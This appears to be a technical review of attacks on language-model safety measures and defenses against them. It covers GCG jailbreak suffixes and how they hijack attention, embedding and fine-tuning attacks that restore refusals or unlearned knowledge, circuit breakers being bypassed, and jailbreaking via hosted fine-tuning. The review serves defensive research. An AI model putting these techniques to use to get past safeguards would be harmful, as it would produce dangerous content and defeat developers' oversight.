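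Researchers can test unlearning against fine-tuning attacks by comparing how quickly an unlearned model and one trained on filtered data learn the material, though the filtered model is an imperfect control if the filter missed some of that material. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model unlearned with RMU returned to the performance of an unfiltered model within 50 steps, while a strictly filtered model needed 350. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), the largest model needed only 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens after document filtering as after RMU, but 13 times as many after a finer filter that removed individual tokens.

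*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether fine-tuning could restore unlearned knowledge of Harry Potter. Fine-tuning reversed negative preference optimization, a common unlearning method, within 10 steps. A model designed to keep such knowledge in a part that developers can switch off relearned it at about the same rate as a control model never trained on Harry Potter. This is what one would expect if switching off that part removed the knowledge.

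Adding other training methods may make a model more resistant to learning the removed knowledge than filtering alone does. In addition to filtering, *DETER* (2026) used some of the removed documents during pretraining to train the model against learning from them. At every model size tested, teaching the model the missing subject took more than twice as much fine-tuning as it did with filtering alone or RMU.

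### Erased concepts in image generators

Developers also try to erase concepts from image generators, such as an artist's style or nudity. After erasure, the name of the concept no longer produces the corresponding images. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (2026), a survey, describes attacks that bring a concept back while the weights stay frozen. They search for a text prompt p, and optionally an embedding z, that maximizes

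S(p, z; c) − λ₁ Δ(p, p₀) − λ₂ R(z),

where S scores how strongly concept c appears in the output, Δ penalizes changes to the original prompt p₀, R penalizes the embedding, and the two λ's set the strength of the penalties. The scorer might be a nudity detector or a model that rates how well an image matches a description.

If such an attack succeeds, the frozen generator can still produce the concept, which is what matters for preventing misuse. Success is weaker evidence that the concept remained in the weights, because the search optimizes for the concept directly. An embedding might rebuild a painter's style from brushwork, colors and subjects that the generator learned from other artists. Training a vector on the answer to a Harry Potter question has the same problem. Better evidence would be a correct detail that the search did not optimize for, such as an accurate view of the back of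 an erased building from an embedding trained on pictures of the front.

The other useful control is again a model that never learned the concept. In a test of fine-tuning attacks on image generators, *UNO* (2025) fine-tuned both unlearned models and a generator trained only on the remaining data on 20 of the forgotten images for 50 steps, then compared how much the share of forgotten content in their output rose. One could also run the same embedding search on both kinds of model. If the generator trained without the concept produced it just as easily, the embedding would be assembling the concept from parts, and the attack would reveal little about what erasure had left behind.

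## What adversarial suffixes of ordinary tokens can do

Someone who can send a model only text can't use the learned vectors that suppress refusals or bring back unlearned facts. They have to find a sequence of vocabulary tokens that has the same effect.

### Searching among tokens

With deterministic decoding, one token at the start of the input can lead to at most as many completions as the vocabulary has tokens. A learned vector does not have this limit, and Petrov and colleagues got almost twice as many completions from LLaMA-7B with one vector as with all its single tokens. The limit for tokens grows quickly with length. A vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 tokens, so a shortage of possible suffixes is unlikely to be the main obstacle. But those 20 tokens contain only about 300 bits of information, while 20 learned vectors can hold about 1.3 million.

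Searching among tokens is also harder because an optimizer can't move gradually from one to another. It can move a free vector slightly, recompute the gradient and move again, but it has to replace a token in one jump. Suppose that embeddings had one dimension, the loss were (x − 1)², and three tokens sat at 0, 1.5 and 4. At 0 the loss is 1 and the gradient is −2, which predicts that moving to 1.5 would lower the loss by 3 and moving to 4 would lower it by 8. The actual loss is 0.25 at 1.5 and 9 at 4, so choosing by the gradient would select the worst token. A free vector would settle at 1, where the loss is zero but no token is located.

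Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the standard search method, therefore uses gradients only to shortlist promising replacements for each token. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to find suffixes that make a compliant opening likely. At each step, GCG tries many single replacements from the shortlist and keeps the suffix with the lowest loss. With the settings described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), one run tests about 256,000 candidates to find a 20-token suffix. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text unreliable, although similar methods reliably break defenses for image classifiers, where pixels can change by small amounts.

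Another approach starts in embedding space. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) train vectors with a penalty for distance from real tokens' embeddings, and regularly replace each vector with the nearest token's embedding.

### Hard prompts in theory

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves several limits for a simplified transformer with fixed weights and no normalization layers. The limits apply when one prompt has to serve every query in a task and its length grows at most polynomially with the length of the answers. The measure of success is the loss, the negative log-probability of the correct answers. The prompt comes before the query, so the theorems don't directly cover suffixes.

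Deciding whether a good enough prompt exists is NP-complete, even for a single query and answer, so no known algorithm can solve every case quickly. The proof builds a transformer around a logic puzzle. The frequency of each token in the prompt sets a variable in the puzzle to true or false, and the transformer gives the right answer only if these values solve the puzzle. This is a worst-case result, so finding a prompt for a particular chat model may be much easier.

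For any transformer, a prompt much shorter than the answer barely changes the average loss per token once the answer is long enough. The prompt can strongly affect the first words, but the answer's own tokens then receive a growing share of the attention. How long the answer must be depends on the model's weights. If attention scores can differ by 20 before exponentiation, one token can get e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as much raw attention as another, so a few prompt tokens could outweigh an answer of any realistic length.

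A small change in average loss can also come with a complete change in behavior. Suppose that a suffix raises the probability of a compliant opening from 0.001% to 90% and has no effect on later tokens. The total loss falls by ln(90,000), or 11.4, which is only 0.011 per token for an answer of 1,000 tokens. The suffix hardly helps by the theorem's measure, yet the model now usually complies. A short prompt may therefore be unable to teach a model a long new skill but still able to bring out one it already has.

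Very long prompts can make the query almost irrelevant to the answer. If the prompt is long enough compared with the answer, the model gives that answer nearly the same probability for any two queries that have the same length and end in the same token. How long the prompt must be for this to happen depends on the weights too. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, at least in some transformers.

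Yu and colleagues illustrate this with 90 problems from the AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. Qwen-14B solved 19 without a prompt and 19 with a short request for a strict proof. It solved 72 when each problem came with a hint condensed from its own solution, and 61 when each came with the hints for all 90 problems. Three other models showed the same pattern. Irrelevant hints evidently lowered the score, but the relevant ones gave away part of the solution, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. The short request left the number of solved problems unchanged in all eight comparisons, which is surprising for randomly sampled answers.

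Their last result is that, in the worst case, the number of training examples needed for a prompt to generalize grows in proportion to the prompt's length. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000, the formula requires about 176,000 examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the success rate on new queries is within 10 percentage points of the rate in training. In experiments, however, suffixes trained on a single request sometimes work on others.

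### Suppressing refusals with text

Zou and colleagues' suffixes looked like nonsense, but they often worked on requests and models that were not used to find them. Later results are mixed.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on three open models. With GPT-4o as the judge, the attack succeeded on 62.6% of harmful requests for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% for Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. Keyword matching gave higher rates of 93.3% for Qwen and 68.7% for Llama, but it didn't work for GPT-OSS, which rarely used the listed refusal phrases when it reasoned before answering. On requests for harmful code, GPT-4o put the success rate for GPT-OSS at 12.3%.

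Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to model size, but the models also differ in developer and safety training. The study's search tested about one thirteenth as many candidates as a standard GCG run, so a longer search might have done better on GPT-OSS.

The type of safety training may matter as well. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found that models trained with preference optimization, which compares better and worse responses, were extremely hard to jailbreak, even with suffixes optimized directly on them, while models only fine-tuned on example responses were highly vulnerable. But preference training doesn't make a model immune. Llama 2's training included human preferences, yet the best of several token suffixes found by Zhao and colleagues made it answer 77.8% of 520 harmful requests.

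### How a suffix takes effect

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) optimized 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each on one request, and tested them on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

To find out how the suffixes worked, the researchers blocked attention to them from different parts of the text. The chat template, a few tokens that the software inserts between the user's message and the response, mattered most. When its tokens could not attend to the suffix, almost all of 1,000 successful jailbreaks failed. For most suffixes, blocking this attention also defeated more than 60% of attacks in which the researchers had supplied a compliant opening to the response, so the suffix must do more than produce the first words.

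Ben-Tov and colleagues also took prompts that had failed and replaced the attention outputs at their template tokens with those from successful attacks on the same requests. In most cases, the model then complied. Since the right vectors at a few positions after the request were enough, a token suffix and learned vectors at those positions could work in much the same way.

Part of the effect comes from the suffix crowding out the request. At the last template token, GCG suffixes contributed about 1.5 times as much to the attention output as other added text, including a handwritten jailbreak. In Gemma's later layers, the request's contribution almost vanished. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to dominate more strongly. The model can still attend to the request while it writes its response, which is presumably why it answers the right question. Weakening this dominance inside the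 model at least halved the attacks' success, with little loss of the model's usefulness.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, measured how far suffixes push a model away from refusal. If r is the refusal direction, a the internal vector at the end of a request, and a′ the same vector with the suffix added, the push is

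a · r − a′ · r.

Researchers made 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on four models and tested every suffix on the other requests. When the other factors were at their averages, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3 to 37, depending on the model. Similarity between the original request and the new one mattered little. Some suffixes failed on the request used to find them but worked on others.

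These are correlations, but Ball and colleagues also changed the search to reward a larger push. On Llama 3.2 1B, the average success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings. This supports a causal role for the push, but the low rates also show that a typical suffix rarely works across requests on that model.

### From one model to another

A soft prompt trained for one model normally doesn't work on another, but anyone can send the same text suffix to both. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested whether this helps an attacker with access to only one model's weights. The researchers optimized suffixes on Qwen3-4B to make hidden instructions more effective, then used them unchanged on seven other models.

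| Model | Suffixes for a single task | Universal suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |

The universal suffixes were weaker on the source model but kept more of their success on the larger Qwen models. Transfer outside the Qwen family largely failed, apart from the small effect on Gemini. The test used only 20 pairs of tasks, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

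Jailbreak suffixes also transfer unevenly between models. Meade and colleagues found this among 13 open models. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama, and that Qwen was easier to jailbreak. A suffix that works on many requests therefore may not work on many models.

### Reproducing an effect of fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues compared token suffixes, learned vectors and fine-tuning on the same data. They built one set of 1,000 harmless questions with answers written as lists of points, and another with answers written as poems. The table shows how often Llama 2 7B then gave harmful answers to harmful requests, which the original model never did.

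| Training answers | Token suffix | Learned vectors as suffix | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of points | 67.8% | 99.4% | 80.4% |
| Poems | 0.0% | 3.8% | 14.2% |

For lists, the token suffix closed 84% of the gap between the original model and the fine-tuned one, and the learned vectors went beyond it. For poems, neither suffix had much effect. The choice of data mattered more than the method, even though none of the training answers was harmful.

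The token suffix also led Llama 2 to answer 86.8% of ordinary questions as lists, compared with 98.4% for learned vectors. Zhao and colleagues suspect that lists weaken refusals because answers to harmful requests are often step-by-step instructions. An ordinary request for a numbered list would be a natural control, since a model can follow one without an optimized suffix. The experiment shows that text can reproduce a change in style and one of its side effects, but safety training involves finer distinctions between requests.

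Features found in embedding space can also be transferred to a closed model through its training data. Zhao and colleagues added learned suffixes to harmless prompts, collected the responses and filtered out anything harmful. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on two such datasets through OpenAI's service. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o answered none of the harmful test requests. It answered 73.5% after training on one dataset and 99.2% after training on the other. The vectors could not be put into GPT-4o directly, but training on the response style they produced was enough to cause this change.

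### Defensive strings

Developers can run the same search to protect a model. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024) introduces RPO, which searches for a string of tokens that keeps responses harmless. It alternates between finding a jailbreak that works despite the current string and changing the string's tokens to restore a harmless response.

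Nasr and colleagues tested RPO with attacks designed to get around it. An attack that trains another language model to write jailbreaks succeeded 98% of the time, and a gradient-based attack 96%. Much the same kinds of attack worked with and without the defense. The string's protection against a fixed set of attacks did not extend to new ones.

The five learned vectors against prompt injection held up better, roughly halving the success rate of adaptive attacks. But they faced a different threat and attack method, so this doesn't prove that vectors defend better than text. RPO's failure also doesn't show that weight updates are safer. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defenses, some of which retrain the model, and bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time.

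### Putting a soft prompt into words

If one could translate a soft prompt into text, a result found in embedding space would carry over directly to models that accept only text. The simplest method is to replace each vector with the nearest token. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) cites work by Khashabi and colleagues (2022) showing that the resulting text is often misleading and sometimes contradicts the task the soft prompt performs.

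A readable translation of a vector can leave out what makes the vector effective. Zheng and colleagues' safety vectors usually decoded to the written prompt they had started from, yet they prevented far more harmful answers than that prompt did. Rounding each vector to the nearest token removes the small differences that produced the improvement.

Kongsomjit and colleagues instead used LoRA to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to turn soft prompts into descriptions of their tasks. They had tuned these soft prompts, each 20 vectors long, on the original model for hundreds of language tasks. On tasks outside the training set, the descriptions had a cosine similarity of 0.427 with the true instructions and a word-overlap score (ROUGE-L) of 0.238. InSPEcT, an earlier method that has the model describe its own soft prompts without extra training, scored 0.269 and 0.143.

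A stricter test is to use the description as a prompt. The researchers generated ten descriptions for each task, kept the one that did best on the training examples, and measured how closely the model's outputs matched the correct ones. The descriptions scored 0.22 on average and the soft prompts about 0.70, so the descriptions achieved 32% of the soft prompts' performance.

That figure overstates how much of the soft prompts' benefit the descriptions keep, because a generic prompt also scores above zero. If it scored 0.10, for example, the descriptions would close (0.22 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10), or 20%, of the gap between the generic prompt and the soft prompts. Better translation might not help much, since the true instructions did only slightly better than the descriptions. The soft prompts were trained on hundreds of examples, so they probably encode details of the expected output that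 the instructions left out.

Some translations were essentially correct, and others were far off. One task was to rate film reviews on a five-point scale from terrible to great, but the translator described it as sorting sentences into invitations, calls to retweet and other information. The descriptions also worked on GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, without a drop in performance.

### Predicting success in text

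Zhao and colleagues directly compared learned vectors with token suffixes seven times, using the same model and training data in each pair. The token suffix always did worse, by 2 to 32 percentage points. When they trained suffixes on harmful answers, learned vectors succeeded on 100% of requests for Llama 2 and token suffixes on 77.8%. The rates were 99.4% and 97.5% for Vicuna, and 100% and 92.3% for Mistral. The poems on Llama 2 were the only case in which learned vectors almost failed, and the only one in which token suffixes failed completely.

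For these models, success in embedding space was a good guide to whether some text would work, but not to how often text would work. All three models date from 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters. GCG's 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B suggests that the difference between embedding and text attacks may be larger for newer models. Checking this would require an embedding attack on GPT-OSS-20B with the same requests and judge.

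The prediction should also be worse for behaviors that require more information. Turning refusals off may take very little, because the model can already answer, but forcing an arbitrary output takes much more. A single learned vector could make Llama 2 produce a string of 150 random characters. Text prompts would need at least 66 tokens to specify any such string, because each string needs a different prompt.

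If no set of 20 vectors placed after the request produces a behavior, no 20-token suffix can produce it either, because the suffix's embeddings would be one of those sets. Because gradients are more reliable in embedding space, a failed search there is better evidence that no such suffix exists than a failed search among tokens, though it isn't proof. It also wouldn't rule out a longer prompt or one that presents the request differently, such as the fictional framing that got past RPO.

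## Training models to withstand embedding attacks

Embedding attacks are fast enough for developers to run during training, so that the model learns to behave well despite them. This is a form of adversarial training, which researchers had already used to protect image classifiers from small changes to pixels.

### Alternating attack and training

Each round has two steps. With the weights fixed, an optimizer looks for the most damaging change to the request's embeddings within some limit. The developer then updates the weights so that the model behaves well despite that change, and the next round attacks the updated model. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, start from the standard objective, which one can write as

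min_θ E [ max_{‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where θ stands for the weights, x for the request's embeddings, y for the right response, δ_i for the change to the i-th embedding, ε for the largest change allowed, L for the loss and E for the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training.

For refusals, Xhonneux and colleagues choose δ to make a particular harmful response ŷ more likely. They then update the weights to minimize

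−log f_θ(y | x + δ) + log f_θ(ŷ | x + δ),

which makes a short refusal y more likely and the harmful response less likely.

As a simplified example, suppose a model refuses whenever a refusal score is above zero, and a harmful request scores 2. If moving the embeddings by one unit can change the score by 30, an attacker who can move them by at most 0.1 can lower it by 3, to −1, and the model complies. Training could raise the initial score to 4 or halve the effect of a one-unit move to 15. The same attack would then leave a score of 1 or 0.5, so the model would refuse. An attacker who can move the embeddings by a full unit would still defeat either version, so robustness within the limit used in training doesn't imply robustness beyond it.

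The attack step takes much less computation when it works on vectors instead of tokens. An earlier method, R2D2, trains against suffixes found by GCG. Because tokens can't be changed gradually, R2D2 has to test many replacements, which takes 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes through the model for each training example. Vectors can be adjusted directly along the gradient, so Xhonneux and colleagues take ten steps with one forward and one backward pass each, or 20 passes instead of 2,570. Updating the weights on one batch took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 seconds for R2D2.

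### Perturbing the input embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues propose two versions of this training. CAT adds ordinary conversations to the training data so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. CAPO uses no such data and instead discourages the model from moving far from its original probabilities. Both cap the change in each embedding at 5% to 10% of the average embedding length.

The training worked well against text attacks. PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 10% of the time against Zephyr 7B after CAT and 40% after R2D2. Phi-3-mini, a small model trained with CAPO, resisted every attack in the main test. Training Gemma with CAPO but without the perturbations brought no improvement, so the benefit must have come from the perturbations. However, these tests used only 40 harmful requests.

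Later results on other models were less consistent. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates averaged over direct requests and three kinds of text attack. CAT lowered the average for Zephyr from 85.6% to 5.0%, but also lowered its MMLU score by about three percentage points. On Mistral 7B, the average was 10.0% after CAT but 44.1% after CAPO. The paper's own method, WARDEN, gives more weight to the training examples where the attack does the most damage, and it lowered the CAPO figure to 20.6%. On Llama 3 8B, one version of WARDEN blocked every attack but scored only 65% on a set of simple harmless requests.

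Standard benchmarks can miss this kind of over-refusal. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that MMLU is normally run without the chat template, so a model can score well on it and still refuse most requests in a chat. They also found that models learned to associate refusal with the phrasing of the training requests. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when asked politely, and it showed the same pattern with harmful requests. Models trained with CAT and CAPO refused far fewer harmless requests.

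It isn't obvious why training on such small perturbations helps against text attacks. Replacing a token also changes an embedding, but usually by much more than the training covers. Two perpendicular embeddings of average length are 1.41 average lengths apart, 14 to 28 times the limits used here. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It studies simplified transformers that learn linear regression from examples in the prompt, and derives a bound on their error under suffix attacks. The bound falls as training allows larger changes to the embeddings. It is uncertain how far this result applies to refusals in a chat model.

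### Perturbing the hidden states

Latent adversarial training applies the perturbations to hidden states, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next. This can put the model in states that no input embeddings would produce, much as a prefix can do things that a soft prompt can't. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) chose hidden states because they represent concepts more abstractly than the input does, which might make it easier to remove the mechanisms behind a harmful behavior.

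Let f be the layers before the perturbation δ and g the layers after it. The attack optimizes δ to minimize L(g(f(x) + δ), ŷ), the loss on a harmful response. Training then minimizes L(g(f(x) + δ), y), the loss on a refusal. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb four layers at once, each with its own limit, and only at the request's token positions.

The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B. The last column combines refusal training with perturbations of both the input embeddings and the hidden states.

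| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten by PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Response started with a compliant opening | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG suffix | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Ordinary refusal training accounts for most of the improvement on all the attacks except PAIR. The perturbations helped further, but the experiment on Llama 3 doesn't separate the effects of perturbing hidden states and perturbing embeddings. None of the attacks in the evaluation optimized embeddings, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would withstand an attacker who can. Sheshadri and colleagues also found ways to jailbreak the model by hand.

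In experiments on Llama 2, the combined method took nine times as many passes as refusal training alone, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many.

### Circuit breakers and their re-examination

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, did without an attack during training. They reasoned that many different inputs can lead to the same harmful text, so it might be enough to disrupt the hidden states that produce the text. Their method, representation rerouting, trains a LoRA with two losses. For harmful text, the loss is

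max(0, cos(h, h′)),

where h is the original model's hidden state, h′ is the new one and cos is their cosine similarity. If h = (3, 4), for example, moving it to h′ = (4, −3) makes the two perpendicular and reduces the loss to zero. For ordinary text, the loss is the distance between h and h′, which keeps the model's normal behavior. When a response turns harmful, the model should then break off or produce nonsense.

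On Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers lowered the average attack success rate across ten test settings from 38.1% to 3.8%. The embedding attack's success rate fell from 80.4% to 9.6% on Llama and from 92.1% to 15.7% on Mistral 7B. Scores on tests of conversation and knowledge fell by less than 1%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral.

A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the embedding attack with three changes. They used a different optimizer because the original was very sensitive to its learning rate. They started from the embeddings of a written instruction instead of a row of x's, because models had tended to continue with more x's after the target opening. They also generated 20 responses during each search and counted the attack as successful if any was harmful.

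| Attack on models with circuit breakers | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimizer and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 responses | 100% | 100% |

The new optimizer and starting point required no extra computation, so the original search had evidently missed many inputs that work. The rise from about half to 100% is harder to interpret, because extra attempts help against any model. The same procedure also reached 100% against Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral without circuit breakers. Circuit breakers may still have made the attack slower or individual responses less harmful, but they didn't stop an attacker who could make repeated attempts.

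The loss may also predict behavior poorly. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) trained backdoored models in which very different responses had average hidden states with a cosine similarity above 0.99, while identical responses in different contexts had similarities near 0 or −1. Making a harmful hidden state perpendicular to its old value therefore doesn't guarantee a different response. But they built these models to make the backdoors hard to remove, so ordinary models may not behave this way.

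Other ways of training hidden states look more promising against text attacks. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) trained models to organize their hidden states according to human moral judgments, without training on any responses. This lowered the success rate of HarmBench attacks on Qwen3-8B from 26.2% to 14.7%, whereas preference training on the same judgments raised it by 11.4 percentage points. The model also refused more harmless requests.

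### Training the model to reinterpret the request

Easley and Farquhar's own method, latent instruction representation alignment (LIRA), targets how the model represents a request. Suppose a model refuses a plainly worded harmful request but complies with a disguised version. LIRA trains it to treat the disguised version as it already treats the plain one.

For training, the developer installs a bypass that makes the model comply. Let b be the plain request, m the same request with the bypass, and r the model's refusal of b. The first loss is

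KL(f₀(b, r) ‖ f_θ(m, r)),

which is zero when the trained model f_θ gives the refusal the same next-token probabilities after m as the original model f₀ gave it after b. A second loss keeps the probabilities for benign requests close to their original values. LIRA also blocks the gradients that would change how the model processes the response's own tokens. Training then has to change how the model encodes the request, so it can't just teach the model to produce a refusal at the last moment.

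AdLIRA trains part of the network to act as an attacker. In Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, the first 14 are trained to restore the harmful behavior and the next 14 to suppress it, while the rest stay fixed. Latent adversarial training perturbs each example separately, but this attacker changes weights, so its changes have to work across many requests. A penalty also keeps the attacker from degrading ordinary behavior.

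To test the result, Easley and Farquhar adjusted the request's own embeddings to make the start of a harmful response more likely. When unrestricted, this attack almost always succeeded against every defense, including theirs. Limiting how far the embeddings could move would have made little difference, because successful attacks barely changed the embeddings' length or direction.

They restricted the attacker in two other ways. The first, which they call essential, sets every component of the gradient below a small threshold to zero. The second limits how many coordinates of each embedding the attacker can change, and they varied this limit. At the lowest setting, 3.125%, the attacker controls 112 of the 3,584 coordinates in each Gemma 2 9B embedding, and they are the same 112 in every embedding.

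The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the attacker could change every coordinate but the threshold still applied. The text attack added 60 optimized tokens before or after the request and counted the best of up to ten attempts. Gradient difference is a simpler defense that trains the model to make harmful responses less likely.

| Defense | Gemma 2 9B, embeddings | Gemma 2 9B, text | Llama 3.1 8B, embeddings |
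|---|---|---|---|
| Original safety training | 95.3% | 57.1% | 93.8% |
| Gradient difference | 93.9% | 44.5% | 57.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 93.7% | 22.2% | 65.6% |
| LIRA | 75.0% | 19.0% | 40.6% |
| AdLIRA | 49.2% | 1.5% | 28.1% |

AdLIRA did best in every column. On Gemma 2 9B, it refused none of the harmless test requests and lost 0.2 percentage points on MMLU. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, embedding attacks succeeded only 9.6% of the time, but MMLU accuracy fell by 5.9 points. The gradient threshold for that model was also five times as high, so the attack was more restricted.

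Attacks on the other defenses succeeded more often with only 112 coordinates than attacks on AdLIRA did with all 3,584, which is good evidence that AdLIRA makes the search harder. An attacker limited to 112 coordinates still has considerable freedom. At 16 bits per number, those coordinates hold 1,792 bits per position, about 120 times as many as it takes to choose a token from a vocabulary of 32,000.

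But resistance to this attacker doesn't guarantee resistance to text attacks. Replacing one token with another normally changes all 3,584 coordinates, which the restricted attacker can't do. A model could withstand every change to those 112 coordinates and still comply with a reworded request. Easley and Farquhar's results on text are better evidence about resistance to text attacks.

The gradient threshold is a bigger problem because it restricts how the optimizer searches without ruling out any inputs. Multiplying the attack's loss by 1,000 would multiply every gradient by 1,000 and lift many components over the threshold, without changing which inputs work. A defense could therefore appear stronger merely by making gradients smaller. This may explain some of AdLIRA's advantage, and repeating the attack with a rescaled loss would help test that.

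### Does the protection extend to fine-tuning?

Easley and Farquhar state that LIRA doesn't stop an attacker who can fine-tune the model afterwards. This is unsurprising, since the training makes the model's behavior stable when its inputs or hidden states change, but fine-tuning can change the weights that produce that stability.

The protection may still carry over, because fine-tuning shifts a model's hidden states and a model trained to behave well under such shifts might keep refusing. The defense Vaccine applies this idea by perturbing embeddings inside the attention layers during safety training. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) combines Vaccine with a method that weakens the effect of harmful gradients on the weights, so that a provider can prepare one robust model before customers fine-tune it.

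Tests by other researchers have been discouraging. Hossain and colleagues found that neither a variant of Vaccine nor publicly released models with circuit breakers or latent adversarial training withstood their full set of tampering attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported that latent adversarial training made unlearned knowledge harder to relearn, but Che and colleagues found that tampering recovered more of this knowledge from a model that combined RMU with latent adversarial training than from one with RMU alone.

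A model that resists fine-tuning may not resist changes to its inputs. Models trained on filtered data withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but they could still answer questions about the removed material when the prompt supplied it.

If a learned input makes a model comply, the model still has the behavior, and an attacker can train the weights to reproduce it without the input. A successful embedding attack therefore suggests that the model is also vulnerable to fine-tuning, but a failed one is probably only weak evidence that the model is resistant. Hossain and colleagues' results are weak evidence of how closely the two kinds of resistance are correlated, because only one of their nine attacks works on embeddings. Testing many defended models with several well-tuned attacks of each kind would provide better evidence.

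### Embedding attacks as a worst-case test

The main argument for testing with embeddings is that a text attack may fail only because searching among tokens is hard. An embedding attack takes less compute and can reveal behavior that a better text attack might find later. Xhonneux and colleagues suggest using it to predict resistance to the text attack GCG, and report a correlation of 0.99 between the losses under the two attacks. Their p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, all of them versions of Gemma.

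Schwinn and Geisler propose a more modest use for embedding attacks, as a sanity check. In other fields, unrestricted attacks on continuous inputs should always succeed, so a very low success rate may mean that the attack is faulty. Their results on circuit breakers are an example.

The obvious objection is that someone who can send only text can't use an embedding attack. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) adds that different models have different embedding spaces, so an attacker can't simply find vectors on an open model and use them on another. Zou and colleagues consider the attack unrealistically strong for models that accept only text, as do Schwinn and Geisler.

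A worst-case test such as an embedding attack can also miss improvements against weaker attacks. In Easley and Farquhar's experiments on Gemma 2 9B, circuit breakers lowered the text attack's success rate from 57.1% to 22.2%, but the embedding attack's only from 95.3% to 93.7%.

If unrestricted attacks defeat every model, their success rate can't show which defense is better. A more informative test would measure how success rises with the size of the perturbation, the number of coordinates the attacker controls and the number of attempts. Easley and Farquhar measure this for the number of coordinates. Reporting the results of text attacks as well would show whether a defense that makes embedding attacks harder also protects against the inputs that ordinary users can send.

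## What the evidence means for open-weight and API-served models

Most users of a language model can send it only text, while someone with a copy of the weights can change anything about it. Some services fall in between because they also accept images, raw embeddings or training data. The table sorts the attacks by what the attacker controls.

| The attacker controls | Attacks that apply | Who can filter the responses |
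|---|---|---|
| Text | Reworded requests, adversarial suffixes | The provider |
| Text, images and audio | The same, plus optimized images and recordings | The provider |
| Raw input embeddings | Soft prompts, embedding attacks | Whoever runs the server |
| Training data for hosted fine-tuning | Weight updates on any data the provider accepts | The provider |
| The weights | All of these, plus prefixes and direct edits to the model | Only the attacker |

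Being able to send embeddings is much less useful to someone who doesn't know the weights, because they can't compute gradients. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* searched for embeddings without using gradients, and its attempt to make responses more harmful failed. But if a server runs a model with public weights, an attacker can find the embeddings using their own copy and send them to the server.

Hosted fine-tuning lets customers change a model's weights without seeing them. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten training examples were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5. Screening the examples for harmful content may not prevent this, since GPT-4o answered most harmful test requests after Zhao and colleagues trained it on filtered responses. A service that trained soft prompts for its customers would have a similar problem even if it kept the vectors private,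 because customers would still choose the examples.

### What embedding attacks add when the weights are public

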